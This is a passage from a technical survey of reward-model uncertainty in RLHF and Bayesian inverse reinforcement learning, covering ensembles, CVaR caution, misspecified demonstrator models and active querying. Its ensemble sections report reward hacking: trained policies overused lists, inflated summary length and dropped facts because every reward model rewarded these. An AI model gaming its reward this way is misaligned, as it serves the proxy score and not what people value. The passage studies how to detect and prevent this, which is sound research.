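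Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a few models provide little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. But their ten-model example, on which the one above is based, shows that the shortcut is unsafe when τ is small compared with the spread of the scores.

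They also suggest setting τ equal to the drift penalty η, so that the amount of caution needs no tuning, though they note that the two play different roles. They do not test this in training, and the resulting caution looks too strong. With η = 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in their main reinforcement learning tests, c would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used values such as 0.1 and 0.5.

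### How the same setup can reward uncertainty

The penalised training objective also has a Bayesian interpretation, which leads to the opposite attitude to uncertainty. Suppose a reply with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/τ), where rewards are shifted so that the maximum is zero. If the rewards are known, conditioning the reference model's distribution π_ref on success gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/τ). This is the policy that maximises the penalised objective with η = τ.

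If the rewards are uncertain, the probability of success is the average of exp(r/τ) over the hypotheses. This amounts to scoring each reply by

τ log E_p[ exp(r/τ) ],

which is the adversary's formula with both signs reversed. Since the exponential curves upwards, a high reward under one hypothesis adds more to the average than an equally low one takes away. The score is therefore at least the average reward, and for a normal distribution it is μ + σ²/(2τ). The reply that divides the ten models scores 0.81 at τ = 1, well above its average of 0.6.

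The calculation is valid if exp(r/τ) is the probability of success. But developers choose τ here to limit drift, and have no reason to expect it to describe how success depends on reward. The bonus also draws the policy towards replies the reward models disagree about, where errors are more likely.

### One reply at a time

The rules above score each reply separately, so the adversary can choose different reward hypotheses for different replies, much like the per-step adversary in Lavaland. But people's preferences don't depend on which reply they get, so a policy should be judged under one hypothesis at a time.

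Suppose readers either like formal replies (+1) and dislike casual ones (−1), or the reverse. A bland style scores −0.2 under both hypotheses. A policy that maximizes each reply's minimum score always chooses the bland style, because formal and casual replies both have a minimum of −1. A policy that is formal half the time and casual the other half averages 0 under either hypothesis, a better worst case than −0.2. As with the coin flip between grass and gravel, mixing helps only if the goal is a good average over many replies.

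Scoring replies separately also hides the difference between isolated and shared errors. Suppose the scores for 1,000 prompts each have a variance of 1. The variance of the average score is 0.001 if the errors are independent, but 1 if they all come from one mistake, such as too much credit for length. The variance penalty for each reply is the same in both cases, although a policy can gain far more from a mistake that applies to every prompt.

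*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) gives both versions of the penalty for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. For the whole policy, the penalty is proportional to the size of the average feature vector. The version for separate replies uses the average size of the vectors, which is never smaller because opposing vectors don't cancel. This version is easier to compute because the best reply to each prompt doesn't depend on the replies to other prompts.

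### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five reward models. Because testing with people would have been expensive, they used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to label the comparisons and later score the policy. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

They first tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With reward models of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, ensembles scored about 30% higher than single models with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance showed no overoptimisation, but using its average score did when labels were noisy.

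With reinforcement learning (PPO), the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a drift penalty of η = 0.01. A single reward model needed η = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Adding a fifth model to the ensemble usually helped little. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three output layers sharing one network did about as well as three separate models while using less compute.

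### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in reward-model training. In one best-of-n test on summaries, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the starting policy's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, 87.3% when they shared pretraining, and 85.3% for single reward models. Cautious rules for combining the members' scores added little. Averaging was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the other rules.

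Reward hacking continued even with separately pretrained reward models. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its replies as lists, although only about 8% of those in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All five reward models rewarded each of these changes.

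No choice of τ or c can correct an error of this kind. If every model overrates a reply by the same amount b, the average, the minimum and the exact formula all rise by b, and the variance doesn't change. The adversary can choose only among the hypotheses in the ensemble, all of which overrate the reply. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can agree on wrong scores far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

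The choice of judge can also hide such errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was the larger reward model, which had been trained on the same data as the ensemble.

### Detecting unfamiliar replies

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, found the same weakness in a five-model ensemble, which was about as confident on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese as on ordinary chat. They propose a single model that gives each reply a normal distribution of rewards, and it was clearly less certain on the unfamiliar material. In training, a policy using a standard reward model began to get worse after about 600 steps. A policy trained with a penalty for uncertainty improved for longer and reached a higher peak.

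However, they measure a reply's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other replies. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal and 0.14 if the means are 4 apart. A reply with an implausibly high score therefore counts as nearly certain, at least until the policy produces many like it.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity more directly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers to school maths problems. The prediction error is small for similar answers and large for unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. They then have a 3-billion-parameter model write up to 512 answers per problem and check whether the chosen answer is correct. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy reached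 with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512, in per cent.

| Problems | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with another reward model, because the answers are either right or wrong. The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, but only slightly on MATH-500. On the two sets that differed from the network's training problems, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Much of that benefit came from avoiding a poor reward model, so a better one might change which method works best.

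A Bayesian last layer estimates uncertainty from the comparisons. It keeps the network fixed and treats the reward as θ · z, where z is the network's summary of the prompt and reply and θ is an unknown list of weights. The method starts with a normal prior over θ and approximates the posterior with another normal distribution. The standard deviation of a reply's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the inverse covariance of that approximate posterior. Each comparison increases H along the difference between the two replies' z vectors. The variance penalty is exact for these normal distributions.

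Yang and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings on a measure that combines accuracy with justified confidence. The results of methods that keep the network fixed depended heavily on whether it had already been trained as a reward model. Yang and colleagues did not train policies with any of these methods, so the comparison doesn't show which best prevents reward hacking. A Bayesian layer also can't detect an error in z, such as when the network gives the same summary to a correct argument and a merely confident one.

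Quantile reward models represent a different kind of uncertainty. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimates 19 points on a distribution of rewards for each reply to capture differences in people's judgements, which more data would not remove. Dorka trained one policy on the average reward and another on −E[exp(−kr)], where r is the reward and k sets how strongly low rewards count. The second policy had better scores in the lower quarter of the distribution and a similar average. Dorka used the same reward model to train and score both policies, so the result shows that the objective can be optimised, but not that people would see fewer bad replies.

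### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu and colleagues apply caution to the whole policy. After ordinary training, they repeatedly adjust the reward model. Each time, a language model generates several replies to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The adjustment lowers that reply's score relative to those of a reference policy's replies, while requiring the reward model to still predict the human comparisons well. One reward model scores all the replies, so the adversary can't choose a separate hypothesis for each. Measuring scores relative to the reference policy's also cancels the arbitrary constants, as baseline regret does.

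They tested this on the summarising task with 1-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often the policy's summaries beat human ones, with the policy's KL drift in brackets.

| Reward model | With drift penalty | Without drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse without any drift penalty, and the policy performed well despite drifting far from the reference. This supports the argument that drift is a poor measure of uncertainty. But its result of 40.8% was barely better than the standard method's 40.2% with the penalty. The benefit was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic model scored 98.3 and the standard method 91.8. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with an ensemble, so these results don't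 show how much it helps to use one reward hypothesis for the whole policy.

Caution can also magnify mistakes in the comparisons. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that maximises CVaR over chance outcomes while an adversary flips some of the labels it learns from. If only the worst 5% of outcomes count, each outcome, along with any error in its reward, can have up to 20 times its normal weight. Compared with maximising the average, this multiplies the sampling-error term in their bound on the agent's total losses by about 4.5 and the flipped-label term by 20. To counter this, they give less weight to comparisons about features the agent knows little about, where a false label does the most damage. This consistently reduced losses under four kinds of simulated attack.

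## When the distribution over rewards is wrong

A cautious agent that learns from demonstrations magnifies errors in its posterior. At α = 0.95, CVaR gives the worst hypotheses up to twenty times their posterior probability. If the agent wrongly moves one percentage point of probability from a return of 0 to a return of −500, its estimate of the average return falls by 5 and its estimate of CVaR by 100. A competent demonstrator also reveals least about the worst hypotheses, so a cautious agent depends most on the least reliable part of its posterior. Some of the error comes from the way the agent computes the posterior and some from the assumptions behind it.

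### Computing the posterior

Bayes' rule gives the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities, but an exact probability requires a sum over all hypotheses. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the sum with a sampler called PolicyWalk, which takes a random walk through the possible reward functions. From the current reward function r, it proposes a nearby one, r′, and moves there with probability

min( 1, P(r′ | D) / P(r | D) ).

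Otherwise it stays at r for another step. In the long run, the share of steps it spends at each reward function matches the posterior. For their gridworld, Brown and colleagues drew each proposal from a normal distribution around the current weights, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They discarded the first 500 samples, which still depend on the starting point, and thinned the rest because successive samples resemble each other.

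A sampler that proposes rewards directly must solve a planning problem for every proposal. ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues use as their reference, samples optimal Q-values instead and computes the reward from them, which takes much less computation. Both samplers approach the exact posterior if they run long enough, but this takes too long when there are many unknowns.

Variational methods replace the random walk with an optimisation. They choose a simple family of distributions, such as normal ones, and look for the member q that minimises

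−log P(D | q) + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is small when q explains the demonstrations well, and the second grows as q moves away from the prior. Fitting q this way is fast, but q can only take shapes that the family allows.

AVRIL, a variational method by Chan and van der Schaar, trains one neural network to give a mean and a variance for each reward and another to give a single estimate of the Q-values. A penalty with strength λ keeps the two consistent. Because a single set of Q-values implies a single best policy, AVRIL leaves out the uncertainty about which policy is best, and its reward variances are too small. In a 3 by 3 gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues found standard deviations below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where ValueWalk's samples gave 40 to 64. The results also depended heavily on λ. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 made almost all the variances vanish, and lowering it to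 0.1 gave back essentially the prior distribution.

QVIRL gives the Q-values a joint normal distribution, including the correlations between them. The correlations matter because the demonstrator's choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values of the actions in each state, so the agent may be very unsure of each value but quite sure of the gaps between them. To get from Q-values to rewards, QVIRL needs the distribution of the largest Q-value in the next state. That distribution isn't normal, so QVIRL substitutes a normal one with approximately the same mean and variance.

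### Calibration in 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 random 8 by 8 gridworlds. In each gridworld, the agent saw five demonstrations of five steps each, which cover at most 25 of the 64 states. If a posterior is well calibrated, its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. The table gives averages over the gridworlds with their standard errors.

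| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% ± 0.4 | 90.1% ± 0.4 | 52.1% ± 0.6 |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% ± 0.3 | 91.3% ± 0.3 | 72.7% ± 0.5 |

The agent knew the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's β, and Bajgar and colleagues drew the rewards from the agent's prior. An exact posterior is calibrated by construction under those conditions, so the test measures how well each method approximates the posterior. All three methods could score worse with a real demonstrator.

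Good intervals for single states also don't guarantee a good CVaR, because CVaR depends on how errors in different states combine. Suppose a route crosses ten tiles, and the reward for each tile has a standard deviation of 1. The total reward has a standard deviation of about 3.2 if the errors are independent and 10 if they are identical, but the interval for each tile is the same in both cases.

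The earlier comparison of mean and CVaR policies for ValueWalk and QVIRL comes from these gridworlds. The table below uses the same scale and adds standard errors, AVRIL, and the best policy for the true reward. The last two columns again use ValueWalk's posterior.

| Posterior and objective | Return under true reward | Average over posterior | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
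| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |

With ValueWalk, caution made no measurable difference to the true return. With QVIRL, caution lowered the true return by 3.9 points, which could be chance given the standard errors. AVRIL's risk-neutral policy did worse than acting at random, and caution raised its true return by 59 points. The cautious AVRIL policy still scored about 39 points below the risk-neutral ValueWalk policy, so in these gridworlds a better posterior helped more than caution did.

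Bajgar and colleagues don't explain why caution helped AVRIL so much. One possible reason is that γ was 0.9, so an agent that stays in one state forever collects about ten times that state's reward. If AVRIL wrongly gives the state a positive mean, the risk-neutral agent may stay there. The uncertainty about the reward is also multiplied by ten, so a CVaR agent has a reason to leave through an exit instead. Leaving was a good strategy in these gridworlds, where the average reward was negative and the most rewarding tenth of the states were exits. In a task that rewards staying put, it could lower the agent's return.

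The last row shows that the best policy under the true reward can still look risky. It visits states that the demonstrations never covered, and although these are good under the true reward, the posterior gives many of them a substantial chance of being bad. A low CVaR therefore reflects the agent's uncertainty about the reward and is only indirect evidence of how the policy will perform.

### Too few samples in the tail

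A sampler can be exact in principle and still estimate the tail poorly. In the factory test, for example, only 20 of the 2,000 samples were in the tail at α = 0.99. Suppose a route has a return of −1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Its true CVaR at α = 0.99 is −100. In a sample of 2,000, each return of −1,000 lowers the estimate by 50. The sample contains two such returns on average, but there is a 14% chance that it contains none, which makes the route look perfectly safe, and a 5% chance that it contains at least five, which makes the estimate −250 or lower.

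Lowering α to 0.9 puts 200 samples in the tail but doesn't make the estimate more reliable. The true CVaR is now −10 and each disaster lowers the estimate by 5, so relative to the true value, the estimate varies as much as before. Reliability depends on how many samples contain the disaster, and the only way to increase that number is to draw more samples or to sample more heavily from the bad end of the distribution and correct the weights.

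Optimisation makes the problem worse, because the agent looks for a policy that does well on its particular sample. Suppose it can choose among ten such routes, each with its own independent one-in-a-thousand disaster. The chance that at least one route has no disaster in the sample is 77%. The agent will then pick a route with no sampled disaster and estimate its CVaR at 0, although all ten are equally dangerous. A designer can catch this by scoring the chosen policy on a second sample not used in the optimisation.

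### A wrong model of the demonstrator

More samples don't help if the likelihood is wrong. At the fork, the agent saw the demonstrator avoid the red tile five times. Suppose that on the sixth visit the demonstrator steps on the red tile while looking at a phone. The table shows the resulting posterior under three models of the demonstrator, with equal prior probabilities as before. The third model adds a 1% chance at each fork that the demonstrator picks a tile at random.

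| Shortfall of the red tile | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 1, with 1% random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.218 | 0.615 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.782 | 0.193 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.0006 | 0.192 |

With β = 1, a single distracted step makes the agent almost certain that the tile is harmless, because the Boltzmann model assigns exponentially small probabilities to large mistakes and does not account for distraction. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.95 would estimate the shortfall at only 0.6. Under the third model, even a risk-neutral agent estimates it at 21. Allowing for an occasional lapse therefore matters far more here than any ordinary amount of risk aversion.

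A low β also made BROIL's cautious policy depart from a demonstrated action, although Brown and colleagues report very similar results over the range of values they tried. The departure isn't necessarily a fault, since a low β is correct if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with four values of β, using each in turn for the demonstrator and for the learner. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it underestimated the demonstrator's rationality, and overall a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. They measured the probability the learner gave to the best action, and did not test risk-averse policies.

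Theoretical results make a wrong β seem less serious than the table does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, an agent that assumes the Boltzmann model and gets only β wrong still ranks all policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this happens in a similar model. A demonstrator with a different level of randomness behaves exactly like one with the assumed level and a rescaled reward, so the error only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, provided the rescaled reward stays within the learner's bounds.

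A cautious agent can't rely on this result, because the agent has limited data and compares the sizes of rewards across hypotheses, so a wrong scale can change which hypothesis looks worst. If the designer has fixed the scale, as Brown and colleagues do by giving every weight vector length one, the agent can't correct a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, and the error distorts the probabilities of the hypotheses instead.

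Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann model recovers the best policy from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. This covers many kinds of imperfect demonstrator, but the result again assumes unlimited data and a single environment. It also concerns only which policies are best, and a risk-averse agent needs to know how bad the others are.

People also depart from the Boltzmann model in systematic ways. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases and compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did much more damage than the biases did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a reward at the bottom because a better one at the top is too many steps away for it to notice. The learner that assumes Boltzmann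 rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. More demonstrations would only make the learner more confident in this conclusion, because the demonstrator would behave the same way every time.

The agent may also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If someone crosses a red tile because the other branch is blocked, an agent that doesn't know about the blockage will take the crossing as evidence that red is acceptable. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) survey such errors and report that work by Freedman and colleagues shows this kind of mistake can be catastrophic in some cases.

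Learning the demonstrator's biases together with the reward doesn't solve the problem on its own. Someone who maximises a reward function behaves the same as someone who minimises its negative, so behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from their biases. Skalse and Abate's survey cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest joint explanation of reward and biases doesn't rule out such degenerate answers. The agent also needs some assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour.

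### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. For continuous actions, they show that for any set of demonstrations there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This demonstrator's probabilities differ from the model's only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, which hardly changes the overall behaviour but greatly changes how well each reward explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator contrived, which seems fair.

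Their optimistic result bounds the average error. Write θ for the true reward parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones. Then

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(demonstrator ‖ model) ],

where the expectation on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change, and the result requires it to be positive everywhere.

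Under this condition, the theorem gives a useful guarantee for parameters that the demonstrations reveal well, but almost no guarantee for the tail, which is what a cautious agent cares about. At the fork with β = 1, the curvature at a shortfall of 10 is 0.000045, so the bound multiplies the model's error by about 44,000. If shortfalls of 100 are also possible, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. The curvature is small for the same reason that the posterior couldn't separate a bad tile from a terrible one.

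Hong and colleagues found in experiments that the inferred rewards became steadily more accurate as the model of the demonstrator improved. In gridworlds and a lunar landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to crash before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. In each environment, the learner inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and computed a single best estimate of it. The results are encouraging for inference of this kind, but they don't test a posterior over many rewards.

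Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward and measure the distance between parameters, even though two reward functions with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare how reward functions rank policies, and they prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead the learner to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

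Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.96 and the learner assumes 0.95. The learner can add 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. But

0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ 0.96Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] − 0.01Φ(s′).

At the true discount factor, only the part in brackets is harmless. The rest is a penalty for entering s′, which is 10 if Φ(s′) is 1,000.

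The example needs a very large Φ, which is unlikely under a prior that favours small rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still included. The two papers are therefore compatible, since small errors in the model are often tolerable when the designer already knows most of the reward's structure but can be disastrous when nearly any reward function is possible. However, an agent that restricts its hypotheses to avoid such disasters is more likely to exclude the true reward.

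### Whether more caution can compensate

More caution can make up for a posterior that is centred correctly but too narrow. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 52% of states. If the errors were normal and only the width were wrong, the intervals would be about 43% as wide as they should be. If the spread of returns is too small by the same factor, an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.9 guards against roughly the worst half of the true distribution instead of the worst tenth. Correcting this through α alone would mean raising it to about 0.99994, where only about one sample in 17,000 falls in the tail. With a normal posterior, the agent could instead multiply the standard deviations by 2.3. But calculating that factor requires the true rewards, which a designer knows in a simulation but not with a real demonstrator.

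Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor also doesn't help when the overconfidence is uneven. In the 3 by 3 gridworld, AVRIL's variance had collapsed in some states and not in others. Doubling every standard deviation would leave the states with collapsed variance looking much safer than the rest, and a more cautious agent would favor them.

CVaR also cannot restore much weight to a hypothesis that the agent has practically ruled out. After the distracted step, the agent with β = 1 assigns a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴² to a shortfall of 100. At α = 0.99, CVaR can raise this to at most 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. A maximin agent that kept all three hypotheses would still guard against the worst one.

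Caution fails completely when every hypothesis contains the same error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot in Lavaland perceived terrain as red, green and blue values, probably none of its reward functions would come close to the true one. Suppose the target is pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red. The reward is a weighted sum of the three colour values, and the robot has learned that the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Yellow is red plus green, so

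reward of lava = reward of target − reward of grass = 1.2.

This holds for every reward function that fits. The posterior has no spread on lava, and the average, CVaR and the worst case all rank lava above the target. Regret doesn't help, since the robot compares its policy with others under the same wrong rewards. More caution strengthens the preference for lava over a harmless blue tile, because the weight on blue is still uncertain. The reward model ensembles in language model training failed in the same way when all their members overrated long answers or lists.

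More evidence of the same kind can make a shared error harder to notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make independent mistakes, but acknowledge that real mistakes may be systematic. If a designer writes reward functions for ten environments and overlooks the same danger in each, a robot that treats them as independent evidence becomes more confident without learning anything about the danger.

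In the colour example, the remedy is to have the robot consider more possible reward functions. A designer can add a fourth feature that equals 1 in every cell, with an unknown weight b. The values of the target and grass still fix the weight on red at 1.2, but lava is now worth b + 1.2, and nothing the robot has learned determines b. If b can be as low as −3, lava may be worth −1.8, so a cautious robot has a reason to go round it. The new feature also makes the reward for all other unfamiliar terrain uncertain, including harmless kinds, so the robot will take more detours. The designer can limit the detours by adding a separate unknown reward only for cells that look unlike anything in training, but the robot must then recognise those cells.

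## Asking for more information, and knowing when enough is known

A robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a key part of the remedy. Suppose a robot passes an unfamiliar object every day. Approaching it is worth 50 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and going round is worth 0. A maximin robot, or one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.9, goes round and gives up 44 a day on average. It learns nothing about the object by avoiding it, so it will go round every day. One answer from the owner might remove the uncertainty, whereas caution only limits the damage it can do.

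### What it is worth to see the reward

Grand-Clément's example, in which two hypotheses disagree about which of two actions earns 1 at every step and which earns nothing, also shows how much an agent can gain by learning. With γ = 0.9, flipping a coin at every step guarantees a return of 5. An agent that sees its first reward needs to flip only once. If it earns 1, it repeats the action for ever, and if it earns nothing, it switches. Under either hypothesis its expected return is

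½ + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5,

close to the 10 it would get if it knew the reward function from the start.

This gain disappears if the adversary may also choose weighted averages of the two reward functions. The adversary then picks a reward of ½ for both actions, and the agent gets 5 whatever it does or has seen. The gain also disappears for any closed, bounded and convex set 𝓡, because such a set contains a reward function under which no policy gets more than the maximin value. An agent facing that reward function gains nothing by identifying it.

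Worst-case return, however, misses most of the benefit of learning. Suppose the two actions earn q and 1 − q, with q between 0 and 1. The agent that observes its first reward can collect the larger of the two from the second step on, so it never does worse than the coin-flipper. If every q is equally likely, its average return is 7.25 instead of 5. Its largest regret is 0.5, compared with 5 for the coin-flipper. A designer who compared only worst-case returns would therefore see no reason to let this agent learn, but would see one under minimax regret.

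An agent that learns from people seldom sees a reward, because it is trying to maximise what someone else values. It has to learn about those values from people, whose time is limited, so it needs a way to tell whether its policy is already good enough.

### Checking a policy before using it

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before the robot is used, they want an upper limit on how far its policy falls short of the best policy under the demonstrator's unknown reward function. If the limit is too high, the robot should ask for more demonstrations.

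Their method starts by drawing N reward functions from the posterior, all with weights whose absolute values add up to one. Without a fixed scale, the shortfall could be any size. It computes the policy's regret under each one and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The value a fraction α of the way up the list estimates the VaR of the shortfall, the amount that the shortfall stays within with probability α. Because a different sample would give a slightly different estimate, Brown and Niekum go a little further up the list, to position

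k = Nα + 1.645 · √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up,

for 95% confidence. Their gridworld tests used about 495 samples. At α = 0.95 the bound is then the 478th value, and at α = 0.99 it is the 494th, the second worst in the whole sample.

They tested the bound on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain and γ = 0.9. The table gives the bound's average size next to a bound derived from Syed and Schapire's guarantee.

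| Demonstrations | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior bound, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Posterior bound, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

The true shortfall was within the bound in 98% of cases at α = 0.95 and in all cases at α = 0.99. Syed and Schapire's guarantee would require 23,146 demonstrations to match the posterior bound from one. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, though. With these weights every reward lies between −1 and 1, so every return lies between −10 and 10 and no policy can fall short by more than 20. The older bound is therefore uninformative even after nine demonstrations. The posterior bound was often about four times tighter than a stronger baseline, the largest difference between the policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's.

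The bound can also rank policies. Brown and Niekum used it to assess three policies, given one demonstration of safe driving in which the car changed lanes at random.

| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

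Feature counts make the safe policy look worst because its lane choices differ most from the demonstrator's. The posterior reflects the fact that the demonstrator steered away from cars.

The 95% confidence covers only the error from having a limited sample, not the error from a wrong posterior. In the gridworld tests, the true rewards came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bound stayed accurate for values of β above 1 and up to 10. At β = 50, the agent trusted the demonstrations too much and the bound was often too low, so a robot that relied on it would have stopped asking too early.

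### Choosing the next question

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the same calculation to decide what to ask. Its method, ActiveVaR, takes the best policy for the most probable reward function and computes the VaR of its shortfall for each possible starting state. It asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest VaR, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest VaR falls below a threshold, which the designer can set to the largest acceptable loss of return.

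An older method by Lopes and colleagues has the agent ask about the states where it is least sure what the demonstrator would do. With this method, the agent's second question in a small gridworld was about a state beside a blue cell, although every route from that side of the grid crosses blue. If no policy can avoid blue, its reward lowers every policy's return equally, so it causes no shortfall relative to the best policy. ActiveVaR instead chose a state beside a yellow cell. On 8 by 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than Lopes and colleagues' method or random questions.

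In a second version, the robot shows what it would do from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad parts. ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds to choose each demonstration. ARC, a method that estimates how much each critique would teach the robot about the reward, took 866 seconds, but the robot learned more from each question. Few people would wait 14 minutes for each question, but ARC may be the better choice when an expert's answers are expensive and the robot can prepare overnight.

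Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shortfall measured from one state may come from a decision further along, where a question would be more useful. Returning to the grass and gravel example, suppose a corridor with only one way forward leads, with equal probability, to a fork where the agent plans to cross grass or to one where it plans to cross gravel. Each crossing has a 4% chance of a shortfall of 100, and the two shortfalls occur under different hypotheses. At either fork the VaR at α = 0.95 is 0. In the corridor, the agent has an 8% chance of a shortfall of 50, so the VaR is 50. ActiveVaR therefore asks in the corridor, but it learns nothing from the answer, so it asks there again. CVaR would avoid this, since it is 80 at each fork and 50 in the corridor.

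Bajgar and colleagues choose questions by how much information the answer should bring. Write H for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The expected information about the reward is

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | r) ].

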